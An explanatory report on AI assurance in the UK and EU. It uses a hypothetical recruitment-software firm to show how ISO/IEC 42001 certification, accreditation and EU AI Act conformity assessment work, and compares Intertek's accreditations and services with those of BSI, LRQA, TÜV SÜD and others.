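# Intertek and its rivals in the UK and EU market for AI assurance

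## How a company gets an AI certificate, and who checks the certifier

AI assurance means measuring and evaluating whether an AI system, or the organisation behind it, deserves trust, and communicating the result to people who cannot check for themselves. Certification is a form of assurance in which an independent body examines something against a published standard and states in writing that it meets the standard. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government unit, lists certification alongside several related techniques. Among these, a bias audit looks for unfair bias in an algorithm's inputs and outputs, and performance testing measures a system against numerical benchmarks.

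Intertek is a London-based testing, inspection and certification (TIC) company. TIC companies charge fees to check other companies' products, sites and procedures against standards. Intertek's AI services include certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for AI management systems. An AI management system is the set of policies, roles, risk processes and reviews that an organisation uses to govern its AI. Intertek's web page on the standard, *ISO 42001*, markets the certificate to organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI.

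A hypothetical firm of sixty people sells recruitment software. Employers upload CVs, and a language model scores and ranks the applicants against the job description. A large employer has told the firm that it buys only from suppliers with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so the firm approaches Intertek.

### What the firm has to build first

The firm first decides what its management system will cover, which may be the whole company or only the team behind the ranking tool. The choice matters to buyers because a certificate that covers only the ranking tool gives them no assurance about the interview chatbot that the same firm sells.

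The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024), an identical national edition of the standard, sets out in full the work the firm has to do inside that boundary. One task is an AI risk assessment. The firm sets criteria for which risks it will accept, then identifies the risks, such as the model marking down applicants with career breaks. It estimates the consequences and, where it can, the likelihood of each risk, and decides which to treat first. The method has to give consistent and comparable results when repeated.

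The AI system impact assessment covers how the tool's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. The firm would have to consider applicants who never learn why no employer called back, and employers who use the score as an automatic cut-off even though the firm sells it as an aid to human judgement. It would then use the findings in its risk assessment. A companion standard gives guidance on these assessments, according to ADR Association's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*.

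Then come the controls, meaning the measures that keep each risk in check. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 of them in nine groups, from AI policy to relations with suppliers and customers. Several bear directly on the recruitment firm:

- recording where its data came from
- setting criteria for validating the model
- keeping event logs while the tool is in use
- giving affected people a way to report harm
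- checking that the supplier of the language model fits the firm's own approach to responsible AI

The firm doesn't have to adopt all 38 controls, and it can add its own. But it must compare its choices with the list and write a statement of applicability, which records the controls it needs and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. A firm that buys its language model and never trains it might leave out the control on data preparation, but would have to give the reason in the statement.

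The firm sets its own risk criteria, objectives (which must be measurable only "if practicable") and pass mark for its model. The standard's main clauses and Annex A set no maximum error rate and no limit on how differently the tool may treat men and women. So an auditor mostly checks whether the firm made its choices in the way the standard prescribes, and whether it keeps to them.

As the last step before the outside audit, the firm audits itself and its top management reviews the results. Intertek Inform, the group's standards shop, lists the internal audit as a separate step before stage 1.

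### The audit

Two standards set out how the certifier should handle the next steps. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers every body that certifies management systems, and its text is publicly available in an identical Malaysian edition, Standards Malaysia's *MS ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* (2017). ISO/IEC 42006 supplements that standard with rules for AI (ISO, 2025). NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, has copied many of the AI rules into a review form, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

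In its application, the firm states the scope it wants, the processes it outsources and whether a consultant helped build the management system. Intertek then decides whether it is competent to do the work, and may decline with reasons. For AI, competence is defined by technical area, which combines a field of AI with a use of it (here, natural language processing and recruitment). The members of the audit team must together cover that area. Under the rules in NABCB's form, each auditor needs four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of experience related to AI systems, 24 hours of relevant training and recent auditing practice. One year is not much experience for judging a ranking model, but the team can bring technical experts. A team leader should normally have taken part in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but during a transition that can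 run into 2027, three audits of information security systems are enough.

Before the audit, Intertek must also ask whether the firm plans to withhold anything as confidential, including source code or raw data. If Intertek concludes that it cannot audit the system adequately without that material, the audit cannot go ahead until the firm grants access. Intertek therefore has no general right to read the code, but it decides what access the audit requires.

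**Stage 1** is a review of documents and readiness. The auditor reads the AI policy, the risk work and the statement of applicability, confirms the scope, and checks that internal audits and management reviews are under way. The details here come from *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a note to clients from the rival certifier LRQA. LRQA usually spends two days on this stage, and a second reviewer there checks the result before stage 2 is confirmed. The auditor warns the client about anything likely to count as a failure later. If the recruitment firm had excluded the control that lets affected people report harm, arguing that its customers are employers, an auditor would probably object, since applicants are the people the tool affects.

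**Stage 2** tests whether practice matches the paper. The auditor visits the firm, interviews staff, watches them work and reads records, always by sampling. For the recruitment firm a sample might be three releases of the ranking model from the past year. For each, the auditor would want to see:

- the validation results, next to the criteria the firm had fixed in advance
- the deployment plan and proof that the firm met its requirements before release
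- the event logs
- some sign that the firm went back to its impact assessment when it made a significant change to the model

An auditor can also treat it as evidence if a developer doesn't know where to report a concern. LRQA also lists "functional testing" of controls and bases its sampling on the number of AI products on the market or the number of users. The general standard names interviews, observation and document review as methods. Auditors can use others, but the list doesn't require them to run a CV-ranking model on test CVs.

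Where the firm falls short of a requirement, the auditor records a nonconformity. It is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results and minor otherwise, though several minor ones about the same requirement can add up to a major one. One release without a recorded approval would probably be minor, while having no impact assessment for applicants would be major. The firm has to work out the cause and the correction itself, because the auditor may not give advice. Before certifying the firm, Intertek only has to accept its plan for correcting a minor nonconformity, but must verify that a major one has been corrected. If Intertek cannot verify this within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat stage 2.

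The auditors recommend whether to grant the certificate, but under the rules in the Standards Malaysia edition, people who did not carry out the audit must make the decision. ISO/IEC 42006 adds that whoever reviews the audit report needs much the same knowledge of AI as the auditors. The certificate gives its scope, its dates and the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. It must also state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The recruitment firm can therefore advertise that it has a certified AI management system and name the certifier, but it may not put the certification mark on the ranking tool or call the tool certified.

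The certificate runs for three years. Intertek must carry out a surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year before the renewal year, with the first within twelve months of the certification decision. LRQA normally visits every six months. Surveillance audits need not cover the whole system, but they always cover internal audits, complaints, changes, earlier nonconformities and the company's use of the certification mark. In the third year, the certifier carries out a recertification audit of the whole system before the certificate expires.

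A software firm may release many versions of its model between two visits. During that time, the main safeguards are the firm's own duty to reassess risk when it proposes a significant change and its contractual duty to tell the certifier promptly about major changes to the management system. Outsiders, such as a rejected applicant, can also complain to Intertek, which must then consider whether the management system is working and may audit at short notice. Intertek must suspend the certificate if the firm persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or refuses a surveillance audit.

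### Who checks Intertek

ISO/IEC 42001 does not stop an unknown company from auditing the recruitment firm in an afternoon and issuing a certificate. Accreditation guards against this by formally checking that a certification body is competent and impartial for a named activity. The UK's accreditation body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which assesses Intertek and its competitors but does not certify the recruitment firm itself. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* names ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 as the standards for certification bodies.

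As part of NABCB's assessment, the certifier fills in a form stating which of its procedures meets each rule, and the assessors mark yes or no and add comments. The rules cover more than auditing skill. For example, a certifier needs liability cover in proportion to its clients' turnover, and it may not subcontract ISO/IEC 42001 audits to another organisation, although it can hire individual auditors on contract.

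UKAS assessors also watch certifiers at work, which UKAS calls witnessed assessment. An assessor could sit in on stage 2 at the recruitment firm to judge the auditor rather than the client. In September 2025 UKAS was carrying out witnessed assessments in the UK, the United States, China and India for a pilot programme. Intertek Certification Ltd was one of the first seven certifiers in the pilot, which has since ended. UKAS gave the first accreditation to BSI, the British Standards Institution.

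An accredited certificate and an unaccredited one can cite the same standard and look much alike. With an unaccredited certificate, the buyer has only the certifier's word that the auditors knew anything about AI, that someone other than the auditors made the decision, and that the certifier had not advised the client. With an accredited one, an outside body has examined those points. According to *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*, a page from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), accreditation by the US body ANAB or another recognised member of the Global Accreditation Cooperation also gives extra assurance that customers and regulators worldwide will respect the certificate. ANSI promotes ANAB's training on the same page, so it has an interest in making this claim.

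Accreditation does not guarantee a good audit, because UKAS sees a certifier's procedures but only some of its audits, and the certifier sees only some of its client's records. An unaccredited audit can still be good. A buyer can look up on the UKAS website which certifiers are accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 in particular, and can ask the certifier whether a given certificate is still valid.

### Advice and certification

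The recruitment firm pays Intertek, which presumably wants to keep it as a client. The general standard recognises this as a potential threat to impartiality but allows the arrangement. Its rules are much stricter for certifiers that assess their own work.

A certification body and any company it controls may not sell management system consultancy, which includes writing the recruitment firm's AI policy or telling it how to set up its risk process. A softer rule applies to a consultancy that is tied to the certifier but not controlled by it, such as a sister company under the same parent. If that consultancy advised the client, the Standards Malaysia text treats the link as a significant threat and gives a two-year wait before certification as "a recognized mitigation". The same wait applies to an individual who advised the client and now wants to audit it.

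ISO/IEC 42006 extends the ban, so a certifier also may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing information security, data protection or risk. It could not, for example, act as the recruitment firm's external data protection officer. It also may not carry out the client's internal audit under another name, such as "inspection" or "assessment". It may run public training courses if the content is generic.

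Intertek says that its assurance arm does no consulting for management system certification, and that any consulting elsewhere in the company is separate from its testing and certification work. Consulting elsewhere in the company seems to be the sort of arrangement the two-year wait exists for, so a client that has taken advice from any part of Intertek should mention it in the application. In practice, the recruitment firm will want one supplier for help and a different one for the certificate.

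### Four things a certificate can cover

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's management system. People also use "AI certification" for certificates that cover an AI product, an assurance process or a person, and each supports different conclusions.

A certificate for the ranking tool itself would be a product certificate. Somebody would have to examine the tool against criteria that other vendors' tools also have to meet, perhaps by measuring how it scores matched CVs from men and women. ISO places schemes for certifying AI products, processes and services under a different rulebook, ISO/IEC 17065. Guidance on designing such schemes for AI systems is still in draft. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), a listing by the German standards institute, shows that the draft is open for public comment until 3 November 2026.

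Certifying an assurance process means certifying the method of checking, such as the procedure the firm, or a laboratory it hires, uses to test ranking tools for bias. The certificate remains valid even if a sound procedure returns a bad result for a particular tool. CDEI's definition of certification mentions products, services, organisations and individuals, but does not list assurance processes separately.

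A personal certificate confirms what somebody knows or can do. The recruitment firm's head of compliance might earn one by passing an exam on auditing AI management systems. Certifiers also rely on such credentials, since ISO/IEC 42006 requires them to show that their auditors hold recognised qualifications in the subject. The head of compliance would keep the certificate when changing jobs, and the firm could not offer it to a buyer in place of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

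## What UK policy and EU law ask of AI certifiers

UK law doesn't require the recruitment firm to hold an AI certificate, or Intertek to be accredited before it sells one. British governments have tried to grow a market for AI assurance with roadmaps, research and modest grants. The EU's AI Act requires checks on some AI systems, but in most cases the company that makes the system does them itself.

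### The 2021 roadmap

CDEI borrowed its model of assurance from accounting. In the extended version of its roadmap, CDEI divides an assurance engagement into five elements:

- a relationship between three parties: the party responsible for the thing under examination, the practitioner who examines it and the user who relies on the result
- a subject matter that people can evaluate consistently
- suitable criteria
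- sufficient and appropriate evidence
- a conclusion

Intertek's audit of the recruitment firm fits this model. The firm is the responsible party, Intertek is the practitioner, and the large employer that asked for the certificate is the user. The subject matter is the management system, the criteria come from ISO/IEC 42001, the sampled records are the evidence, and the certificate is the conclusion. The model fits less well if the employer wants to know whether the tool ranks applicants fairly, because that is a different subject matter from the management system. CDEI recognised the general difficulty, saying that where an assessment is open to dispute, the user has to share the criteria or at least agree to them.

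The short version of the roadmap names six areas that needed work. CDEI wanted buyers to demand evidence about AI risks, a competitive market to supply it, and common standards to check against. It also wanted a profession of assurance practitioners, regulators who turn their concerns into checkable requirements, and a larger role for independent researchers.

Certification depends mostly on the third of these, standards. CDEI gave priority to standards for management systems and risk management, which organisations can be certified against, and to standards for measuring risk and performance. It doubted that anyone would agree on universal pass marks for performance, because acceptable risk varies so much between uses. As a precedent for starting with management systems, it cited early sustainability certification, which looked at farming practices because they are easier to observe than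 farming's environmental effects. CDEI also warned against certifying anything without a standard, because a certificate based only on the assessor's judgement can give false confidence. It thought accrediting particular certification schemes would be a practical first step.

ISO/IEC 42001 has roughly followed that order, since the standard was published in 2023 and certifiers were accredited later. The wider aim was a "thriving and effective" assurance ecosystem within five years of 8 December 2021, that is, by 8 December 2026.

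### The size of the market

In November 2024, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which took over this work, published a first survey of the market, *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024). The consultancy Frontier Economics did the economic analysis. Other contractors surveyed 1,347 business leaders online, interviewed 30 senior ones and ran focus groups with 35 members of the public. The economic data are probably older than the publication date suggests. A notice on the government's procurement site, Contracts Finder (2023), lists a Frontier contract, apparently for this analysis, running from late November 2023 to March 2024.

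DSIT estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK: 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms, 84 specialists and 33 companies that use AI and assure it in house. Together they employed 12,572 people and generated £1.01 billion of gross value added (GVA), the value of their output minus the cost of the goods and services used to produce it. The specialists generated £0.36 billion of that.

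Very little of this was certification. The two main product groups were advice or training and technical tools for assessing AI systems. DSIT thought accreditation services might become a third, but found no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance in the UK. The £1.01 billion is therefore a poor guide to what Intertek and its rivals can earn from certificates. Of the business leaders surveyed, 98% knew of risk assessments, but only 61% knew of conformity assessments, which include certification.

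DSIT has since published two very different projections for 2035. The 2024 study has £6.53 billion of GVA, and DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) has £18.8 billion. Starting from £1.01 billion in 2024, with eleven years of growth, the implied yearly rates are:

- (6.53 ÷ 1.01)^(1/11) − 1 ≈ 18.5%
- (18.8 ÷ 1.01)^(1/11) − 1 ≈ 30.4%

According to Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, the lower figure assumes that the market keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many of the present barriers persist. The minister's foreword to the 2024 study makes the same figure conditional on government action, which Frontier did not. The higher figure depends on removing barriers to AI adoption across the economy, a much larger condition and one that assurance firms can do little about. DSIT does not show the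 calculation behind it in the roadmap.

The £18.8 billion is therefore better read as an aspiration than a forecast, and people have quoted it loosely. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* applies it to the whole AI market. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) brings the date forward to 2030, which would take growth of about 63% a year. The number of firms is also unclear. The 2025 roadmap's foreword gives the number of companies as 524, while its introduction gives 161 "UK-based assurance firms" and attributes that figure to the 2024 study. The roadmap does not explain the difference.

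### People first, firms and methods later

By September 2025, DSIT's main worry was quality. Buyers could not easily tell good assurance providers from bad ones, and DSIT considered three ways to help them.

The three options were to certify or register qualified individuals (professionalisation), certify providers' methods (process certification), and accredit the firms themselves.

DSIT chose professionalisation for the near term. Assurance firms could use it to show that they employ qualified people, and BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT, had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals. The UK Cyber Security Council, which sets professional standards for cybersecurity, offered a model to copy. But DSIT thought it was too soon for a regulated profession. It wanted a code of ethics and a skills framework first, and saw AI auditing as a possible first specialism because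 it is more mature than the rest of the field.

DSIT argued against process certification partly because it can be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the price. Assurance providers also combine methods differently for each client, and a certified method is harder to update. I think most auditors would accept that DSIT's best argument is that good practice is still emerging, so a quality mark could imply a consensus that doesn't exist.

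DSIT judged that accrediting AI assurance firms was premature because the market was broad and few standards existed to accredit them against. It is hard to write one set of requirements for both a bias-testing start-up and a company that audits governance. DSIT made an exception for management systems, where it thought accredited certification might be the most feasible way to raise quality in the near term. UKAS has since begun to grant accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001, so the judgement that accreditation was premature is already out of date for the certificate that Intertek sells.

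DSIT left the certification of AI products out of the roadmap's scope and said only that its approach would complement a product regime if one emerged. Frontier Economics had gone further, listing accreditation schemes for assurance products as well as professionals among five policy areas that could help the market grow. The omission matters for the large employer in the example, because it would learn more from a register of auditors about the person who visited the recruitment firm but not about how the ranking tool treats applicants.

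The roadmap imposes no new duties on certifiers. It is most likely to affect how they show that their auditors have the qualifications ISO/IEC 42006 requires, because a British register could become a common way to do so.

### Delivery in 2026

In June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium for an initial one-year term. BCS leads it. The other founding organisations are UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Chartered Quality Institute. Two independent experts are also members, and the trade association techUK runs an industry advisory group.

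The consortium has five workstreams. In the first year, BCS expects them to produce:

- a framework of skills and competencies
- a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registration
- requirements on the information that assurance providers need from their clients
- recommendations on data standards and on compatibility with other countries' frameworks, including those of the EU and the US
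- recommendations on how to build the profession

The work on information could be the most useful to auditors, who currently have to negotiate access to source code and data with each client. BSI competes with Intertek for ISO/IEC 42001 clients while also helping to define what a competent assurance professional should know. Intertek is not a founding member.

Most of the money has gone to measurement. DSIT promised £11 million for an AI Assurance Innovation Fund, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. In January the government announced a Centre for AI Measurement at NPL, the UK's national measurement institute. *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) puts the government's investment at £10.5 million, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes the Centre as part of the £11 million fund. If both are right, about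 £0.5 million of the fund remains for everyone else. techUK's *One year on* (2026), prepared for a meeting on 28 September, still refers to the fund "as it opens for applications".

DSIT (2026) asks the Centre in its contract notice to speed up the creation of testing tools, research good practice and performance measures, and help companies develop and validate assurance products. An earlier DSIT notice gives estimated contract dates of April 2026 to March 2030. *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (Crick, 2026) reports that NPL was collecting evidence until 9 October to help decide which testing problems to take up first. If the Centre succeeds, certifiers could eventually run agreed tests, which CDEI asked for in 2021, on a product like the ranking tool.

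Andy Burnham has since replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister; the government's AI Security Institute (2026) addressed a letter to him in that role on 29 November. His government appears to have kept the assurance policy without giving it much prominence. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister who launched the consortium, is still in post and says in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that he now has a seat at the cabinet table. The new measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) mainly concern cyber defence and incidents involving AI agents. They include support for AI verification, meaning checks on claims about how developers built and tested their systems, with details to follow. The measure overlaps with assurance but is aimed at the most serious risks, not at the average supplier of business software.

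Writing in November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri treat the roadmap and the fund as current policy. They want the AI Security Institute to help set requirements for firms that assure AI in critical infrastructure, and UKAS to certify the firms that meet them. Their proposal is close to the accreditation route that DSIT had put off, and they concede that it would need a political decision to widen the Institute's remit. The main test of the government's commitment will probably come in mid-2027, when the consortium's first year ends.

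CDEI's five-year target has been half met at best. There is now a management system standard, and accreditation for the bodies that certify against it, but there is not yet an AI assurance profession. techUK says the field lacks an agreed competency framework, clear career pathways and a professional body to uphold standards. It also reports growing demand from investors, insurers and procurement teams, though as a trade association it has an interest in saying so. In 2026, both techUK and BCS were still quoting the 2024 estimate of market size, which makes it hard to judge how much the market has grown since.

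### Who does the checking under the EU AI Act

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) applies to providers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based. A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or commissions one, and puts it on the market under its own name. The strictest general duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which must pass a conformity assessment before sale. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed those duties from August 2026 and August 2027 to the dates below.

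| High-risk system | Who carries out the assessment | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Listed biometric uses, such as remote facial recognition | The provider if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need a third-party check under EU safety law, such as many medical devices | The body that checks the product | 2 August 2028 |

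The recruitment firm's tool belongs in the first row, because the Act lists systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. To sell it in the EU, the firm would check its own quality management system against the Act. It would then examine its technical documentation to check that the tool meets the requirements, including those on data, human oversight and accuracy, and confirm that its development process and its monitoring after sale match the documentation. It would then sign a declaration of conformity, add the CE marking and register the tool in an EU database. The firm would not have to involve Intertek in any of these steps. A substantial modification would require a new assessment, again by the firm.

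A notified body is an organisation that an EU member state has designated to carry out assessments required by EU law. For the listed biometric uses, a provider can avoid one only by applying harmonised standards, or common specifications from the European Commission, in full. Where neither exists, the notified body is compulsory. (If the system is for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, a public market surveillance authority takes that role.)

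The notified body's examination goes well beyond an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, covering the technical documentation of the particular system as well as the provider's quality management system. Where relevant, the body gets full access to the training, validation and test data. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the body, it must run adequate tests itself. It can also obtain access to the trained model and its parameters, but only on a reasoned request and after other means have failed. Its certificate lasts up to four years for a listed use, and the body audits the quality management system periodically during that time.

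For AI in regulated products, the AI Act adds its requirements to the existing product check. A company with diagnostic software, for example, would normally have its medical-device notified body examine the AI in the same procedure. That body must first show that it has the independence and expertise to do so. This favours certifiers with an established product-safety business, whatever their position in the ISO/IEC 42001 market.

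### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate counts for in the EU

ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Under such a presumption, authorities must treat a system that meets a standard as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers. Only harmonised standards can confer it. European standards bodies write these at the Commission's request, and the Commission must then publish their references in the EU's Official Journal. CDEI pointed to this mechanism in 2021, when the Act was a draft, as a way to ease trade between countries with different rules.

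ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set its own aims, but the EU AI Act is product law, and its quality management rules are meant to keep each high-risk system within legal requirements that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The rules include duties that a general management standard has no reason to contain, such as procedures for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC therefore drafted a separate quality management standard for the Act, prEN 18286.

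The recruitment firm could still use the impact assessments, event logs and validation records from its ISO/IEC 42001 work as evidence for its self-assessment. But a supplier that presents the certificate as proof of compliance with the AI Act is claiming too much.

### Why a British certifier needs an EU company

A notified body must be established under the national law of an EU member state and have its own legal personality, so a company that exists only in the UK cannot qualify. The Act makes an exception for bodies in countries that have a relevant agreement with the EU, but the UK's 2020 trade agreement with the EU contains no general mutual recognition of conformity assessment.

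British groups therefore need an EU subsidiary, which applies to the authority responsible for notified bodies in its member state. It must show that it is independent of the providers it assesses, competent in the technology and adequately insured. It may not offer consultancy that would compromise its independence. If it has an accreditation certificate from a member state's national accreditation body, the Commission and other member states have two weeks to object instead of two months. UKAS has not been such a body since Brexit, so its accreditation does not qualify for the shorter period. The subsidiary can subcontract some work to colleagues in the UK if the client agrees, but it remains fully responsible for that work.

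## Intertek's AI services and accreditations compared with its rivals'

Intertek began selling ISO/IEC 42001 audits early and was accredited for them before UKAS had accredited anyone. Several competitors have since overtaken it in the UK, and as of 30 October 2026 it did not hold UKAS accreditation for the standard.

### Intertek's accreditation

Intertek added ISO/IEC 42001 audits to its services on 24 April 2024, about four months after the standard came out (Intertek, 2024). On 30 July 2025, it announced that JAS-ANZ, the accreditation body of Australia and New Zealand, had accredited it to certify clients worldwide (Intertek, 2025).

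Intertek therefore sold these audits for about fifteen months without having announced any accreditation for them. Some delay was to be expected, because accreditors want to watch a certifier at work, which means auditing some clients before accreditation, and because ISO/IEC 42006 did not exist until 2025. A company that Intertek certified in that period may still want to check whether its certificate now carries an accreditation mark.

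The UK record is less favourable. In September 2025 UKAS described Intertek and the six other certifiers in the first group of its pilot as "nearing completion". More than a year later, UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for Intertek Certification Ltd lists eleven types of management system, from food safety to anti-bribery, but not AI. The previous version, issued in March, didn't list AI either. The new version adds the 2026 edition of the environmental standard ISO 14001, so the omission isn't due to an out-of-date document.

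The schedules give no reason for it. Intertek may still be going through the assessment or may have decided that one accreditation is enough.

At least four of the other six certification bodies have gained UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS accredited BSI first, and Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported ISOQAR's accreditation on 9 March. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for TUV UK, dated 8 June, also lists the standard. TUV UK belongs to the German group TÜV NORD, a competitor of TÜV SÜD. LRQA has announced its accreditation, although it launched its ISO/IEC 42001 service only in June 2025, more than a year after Intertek.

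Whether this difference matters to the recruitment firm depends on the large employer's contract. If the contract asks only for an accredited certificate, one that Intertek issues under JAS-ANZ accreditation should be enough, provided the employer accepts foreign accreditors. If it specifies UKAS accreditation, the firm would have to use a certifier such as BSI or LRQA, because Intertek can't currently supply it.

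UKAS accredits Intertek for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, but accreditation for one standard doesn't carry over to another. A software company could therefore receive a security certificate with the UKAS mark and an AI certificate without it, both from Intertek and perhaps after a single visit. The company would need to check each certificate for the mark.

### What AI² contains

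Intertek (2025) launched AI² on 23 June, five weeks before the JAS-ANZ announcement. AI² is a brand for a large set of services that clients can buy separately. Intertek sorts them into four modules called Governed, Secure, Transparent and Safe AI. Sorting them by what the client receives (advice, training, a test or a certificate) is more useful.

The advice consists mostly of gap analyses, which compare what a client does with what a standard or law requires. Intertek offers them for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Act, the EU's machinery rules and the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models. It also helps clients write the technical file that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The training ranges from a half-day course on EU rules to courses for people who want to lead ISO/IEC 42001 audits. The consultancy rules that apply to every accredited certifier require Intertek to keep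 its advisory work separate from its certification work.

The tests come closest to what an employer would want to know about the ranking tool. Intertek offers to examine:

- bias in datasets and in a model's behaviour
- the accuracy, completeness, timeliness and representativeness of the data
- how well a model copes with noisy data and unusual cases, and whether its performance drifts over time
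- security, including penetration testing and red teaming, in which testers attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses

For each of these, Intertek names the documents it works from but doesn't give a pass mark. Often the documents don't set one either. One of the two it cites for bias, ISO/IEC TR 24027, is a technical report, which in ISO's usage gives information but sets no requirements. Intertek and the recruitment firm would have to agree on how large a gap between men's and women's scores is acceptable, and the employer would need to see that figure as well as the verdict.

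Intertek also publishes a chart that arranges the services in four stages: planning, strengthening, testing and certifying. The row for ISO/IEC 42001 starts with a gap analysis, continues with training and ends with the certificate. It has nothing in the testing stage, so the recruitment firm could complete Intertek's recommended path without anyone at Intertek running a CV through the ranking tool.

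The row for high-risk systems under the AI Act has the opposite gap, with an assessment of the system but no certificate. That fits the law, under which the recruitment firm signs its own declaration. Intertek's assessment could help the firm find mistakes before signing.

For consumer electronics and some business software, the last stage is an "Independent Performance Validation". This would be the most relevant service for a buyer who cares how a product behaves, but Intertek's description is too short to show what the validation measures or what a client may claim afterwards.

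### The "world's first" claim

Intertek calls AI² the world's first independent end-to-end AI assurance programme. Independent AI assurance was already available in June 2025. DSIT had counted hundreds of firms supplying it in the UK seven months earlier, and DNV, a Norwegian certification company, had published a recommended practice for assuring AI-enabled systems in September 2023. Intertek's own ISO/IEC 42001 audits, which are now part of AI², had been on sale for fourteen months by then.

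The claim therefore depends on "end-to-end", which Intertek doesn't define. Intertek may have been the first to put advice, training, testing and certification under a single AI brand, but a client would gain little from that beyond the convenience of dealing with one supplier.

BSI's claims to have been first are narrower and easier to check. BSI (2025) said on 17 November that it was the first body in the world that UKAS had accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, and UKAS confirms this.

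### BSI and the other rivals

By the time of that announcement, BSI also had accreditation from the Raad voor Accreditatie (RvA), the Dutch accreditation body. On 10 March it added accreditation from ANAB, the US body, and said it was the first certifier to hold all three (BSI, 2026). The combination helps multinational clients whose customers in different countries each prefer a familiar mark. It is less useful as evidence of the quality of BSI's audits, because accreditors work from the same international standards and a second or third accreditor mostly repeats the first one's checks.

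BSI sells algorithm auditing and dataset testing alongside certification, so Intertek isn't alone in offering to examine models and data. BSI has certified Loyalty Juggernaut (2026), a Californian company that makes software for customer loyalty schemes. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the management system behind a range of AI agents. It does not certify the agents themselves, although a reader who sees the product's name in the announcement could easily conclude that it does.

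TÜV SÜD, based in Munich, has certified the Singaporean app developer Vocalbeats.AI to ISO/IEC 42001. According to The Datatech Times' *Vocalbeats.AI wins ISO/IEC 42001 certification for AI governance* (2026), TÜV SÜD also renewed the company's certificates for information security and privacy. Selling all three certifications together is probably a common way for certifiers to enter the AI assurance market, since a certifier that audits a client's security already knows the client's staff and records. Intertek is well placed to do the same, because its UKAS schedule covers both security and privacy. In November 2026 TÜV SÜD launched AI Essentials, a commercial offer separate from DSIT's planned toolkit of the same name.

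SGS, the Swiss testing group, is in much the same position in the UK as Intertek. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for SGS United Kingdom, dated 13 November, has columns for ten types of management system and none for AI. SGS was not in the first group of the pilot, though a sister company elsewhere may hold accreditation from another body. Bureau Veritas, the French group, also sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification, and buyers should ask it the same question about accreditation they ask Intertek.

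The order in which certifiers are accredited for AI has evidently not depended on their size. UKAS's schedule for TUV UK is 14 pages long, compared with 29 for Intertek and 31 for SGS. Large certifiers have more standards to manage, and AI may not be their top priority.

In the table, a dash means that nothing is confirmed.

| Firm | Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 | Testing, EU AI Act status and named clients |
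|---|---|---|
| Intertek | JAS-ANZ, July 2025; not UKAS as of 30 October 2026 | Tests of bias, data quality, robustness and security; AI Act gap analyses and assessments |
| BSI | UKAS and RvA, by November 2025; ANAB, March 2026 | Algorithm and dataset testing; EU accreditation for biometrics; client: Loyalty Juggernaut |
| LRQA | UKAS, after BSI | Functional testing of controls during audits |
| TÜV SÜD | – | AI Essentials, November 2026; client: Vocalbeats.AI |
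| SGS | Not UKAS as of 13 November 2026 (SGS United Kingdom) | – |
| DEKRA | – | EU accreditation for biometrics |
| DNV | – | Recommended practice for AI-enabled systems, 2023 |

The named clients show that these certifiers are issuing certificates, but two press announcements are not enough to establish who leads the market. To establish that, the certifiers would have to publish how many valid certificates they have issued and under which accreditation.

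### Who can do the EU's compulsory checks

Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 does not make a certifier a notified body under the AI Act. BSI's accreditation for the standard comes from RvA, which is in an EU member state, but it too covers voluntary certificates.

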